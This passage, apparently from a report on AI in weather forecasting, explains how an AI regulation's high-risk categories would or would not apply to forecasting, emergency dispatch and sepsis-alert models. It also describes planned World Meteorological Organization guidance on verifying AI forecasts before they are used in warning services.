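The Act does not list weather forecasting as a high-risk use, so a model that only helps a weather service write its forecasts would not normally have to meet these requirements. The same model might have to meet them if it were part of a listed system, such as a safety component in the supply of electricity or water, or a system that sets priorities for sending out fire crews and ambulances. A sepsis alert would usually count as high-risk because the Act covers AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but only the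 person affected has that right, so it does not help a forecaster who is using a model.

For weather services, professional guidance may matter more than this law. The World Meteorological Organization plans to use the results of McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' comparison in its guidance to national services on adopting AI models. Seventeen services are taking part. The project focuses mainly on how to verify the forecasts, including their physical consistency, and treats strong assurances of quality as a condition for using AI models in warning services.
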